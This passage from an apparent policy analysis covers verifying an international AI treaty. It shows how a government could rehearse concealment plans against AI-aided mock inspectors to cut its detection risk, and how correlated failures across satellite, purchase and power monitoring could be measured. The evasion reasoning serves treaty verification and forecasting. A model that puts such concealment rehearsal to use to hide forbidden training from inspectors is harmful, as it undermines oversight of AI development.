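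Someone hiding a project also has to avoid mistakes for as long as it lasts. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, a paper from the American research institute MIRI, contrasts this with ordinary cybersecurity, where one mistake by the defender can be enough to lose a secret. An opponent who has to stay hidden is easier to defend against, because the defender can keep adding ways to detect it. The paper makes this point about data centres that inspectors already monitor, but it also applies to undeclared sites.

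Several governments can also pool port records, satellite images and tips that the concealer does not control, even if each means little alone.

The argument that AI will help cheaters more is that a cheater needs only one success and can choose which plan to try. In a hypothetical case, inspectors would catch half of a government's possible plans, but the government first rehearses each one in secret against its own AI-aided inspectors and abandons four-fifths of those that would fail. Of every 100 plans, 50 that would escape detection and 10 that would be caught then go ahead, so the chance of detection falls from 50 to 17 per cent. Commercial AI could make such rehearsals cheap from the day it is released, while a treaty body is still testing its own software. The inspectors would also learn nothing from the plans they missed.

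The 40 abandoned plans are a success for the treaty, however, because fear of detection stopped them. If the government has only one or two possible sites, rehearsal may lead it to give up. If it has many, how much rehearsal helps depends on how closely the test resembles the real inspection. A government can simulate satellites and commercial classifiers well, but it can't easily simulate a foreign bank's records or find out which of its engineers will talk.

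### What would change the estimate

A forecaster should say in advance which events would change the estimates and by how much. If a classifier succeeded in a national blind test, for instance, the estimate for images might rise from 50 to 70 per cent. That would raise the combined estimate from 85 to 91 per cent if the channels are independent, and from 50 to 70 per cent if they all fail together.

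A training method that needed a tenth of the computing would matter more. A cheater could then train the same forbidden model at a site of only 13 MW, or at the original site in three days. The run would also fall below the treaty's threshold unless the parties lowered it.

Joint exercises could provide the missing evidence on whether detection methods tend to fail together. When a team playing the cheater fooled the satellite analysts, the organisers could record how often the same cover story also fooled the analysts checking purchases and electricity use. If it often did, forecasters should lower their estimate of the chance that at least one method would detect cheating, even if each method performed as expected on its own.
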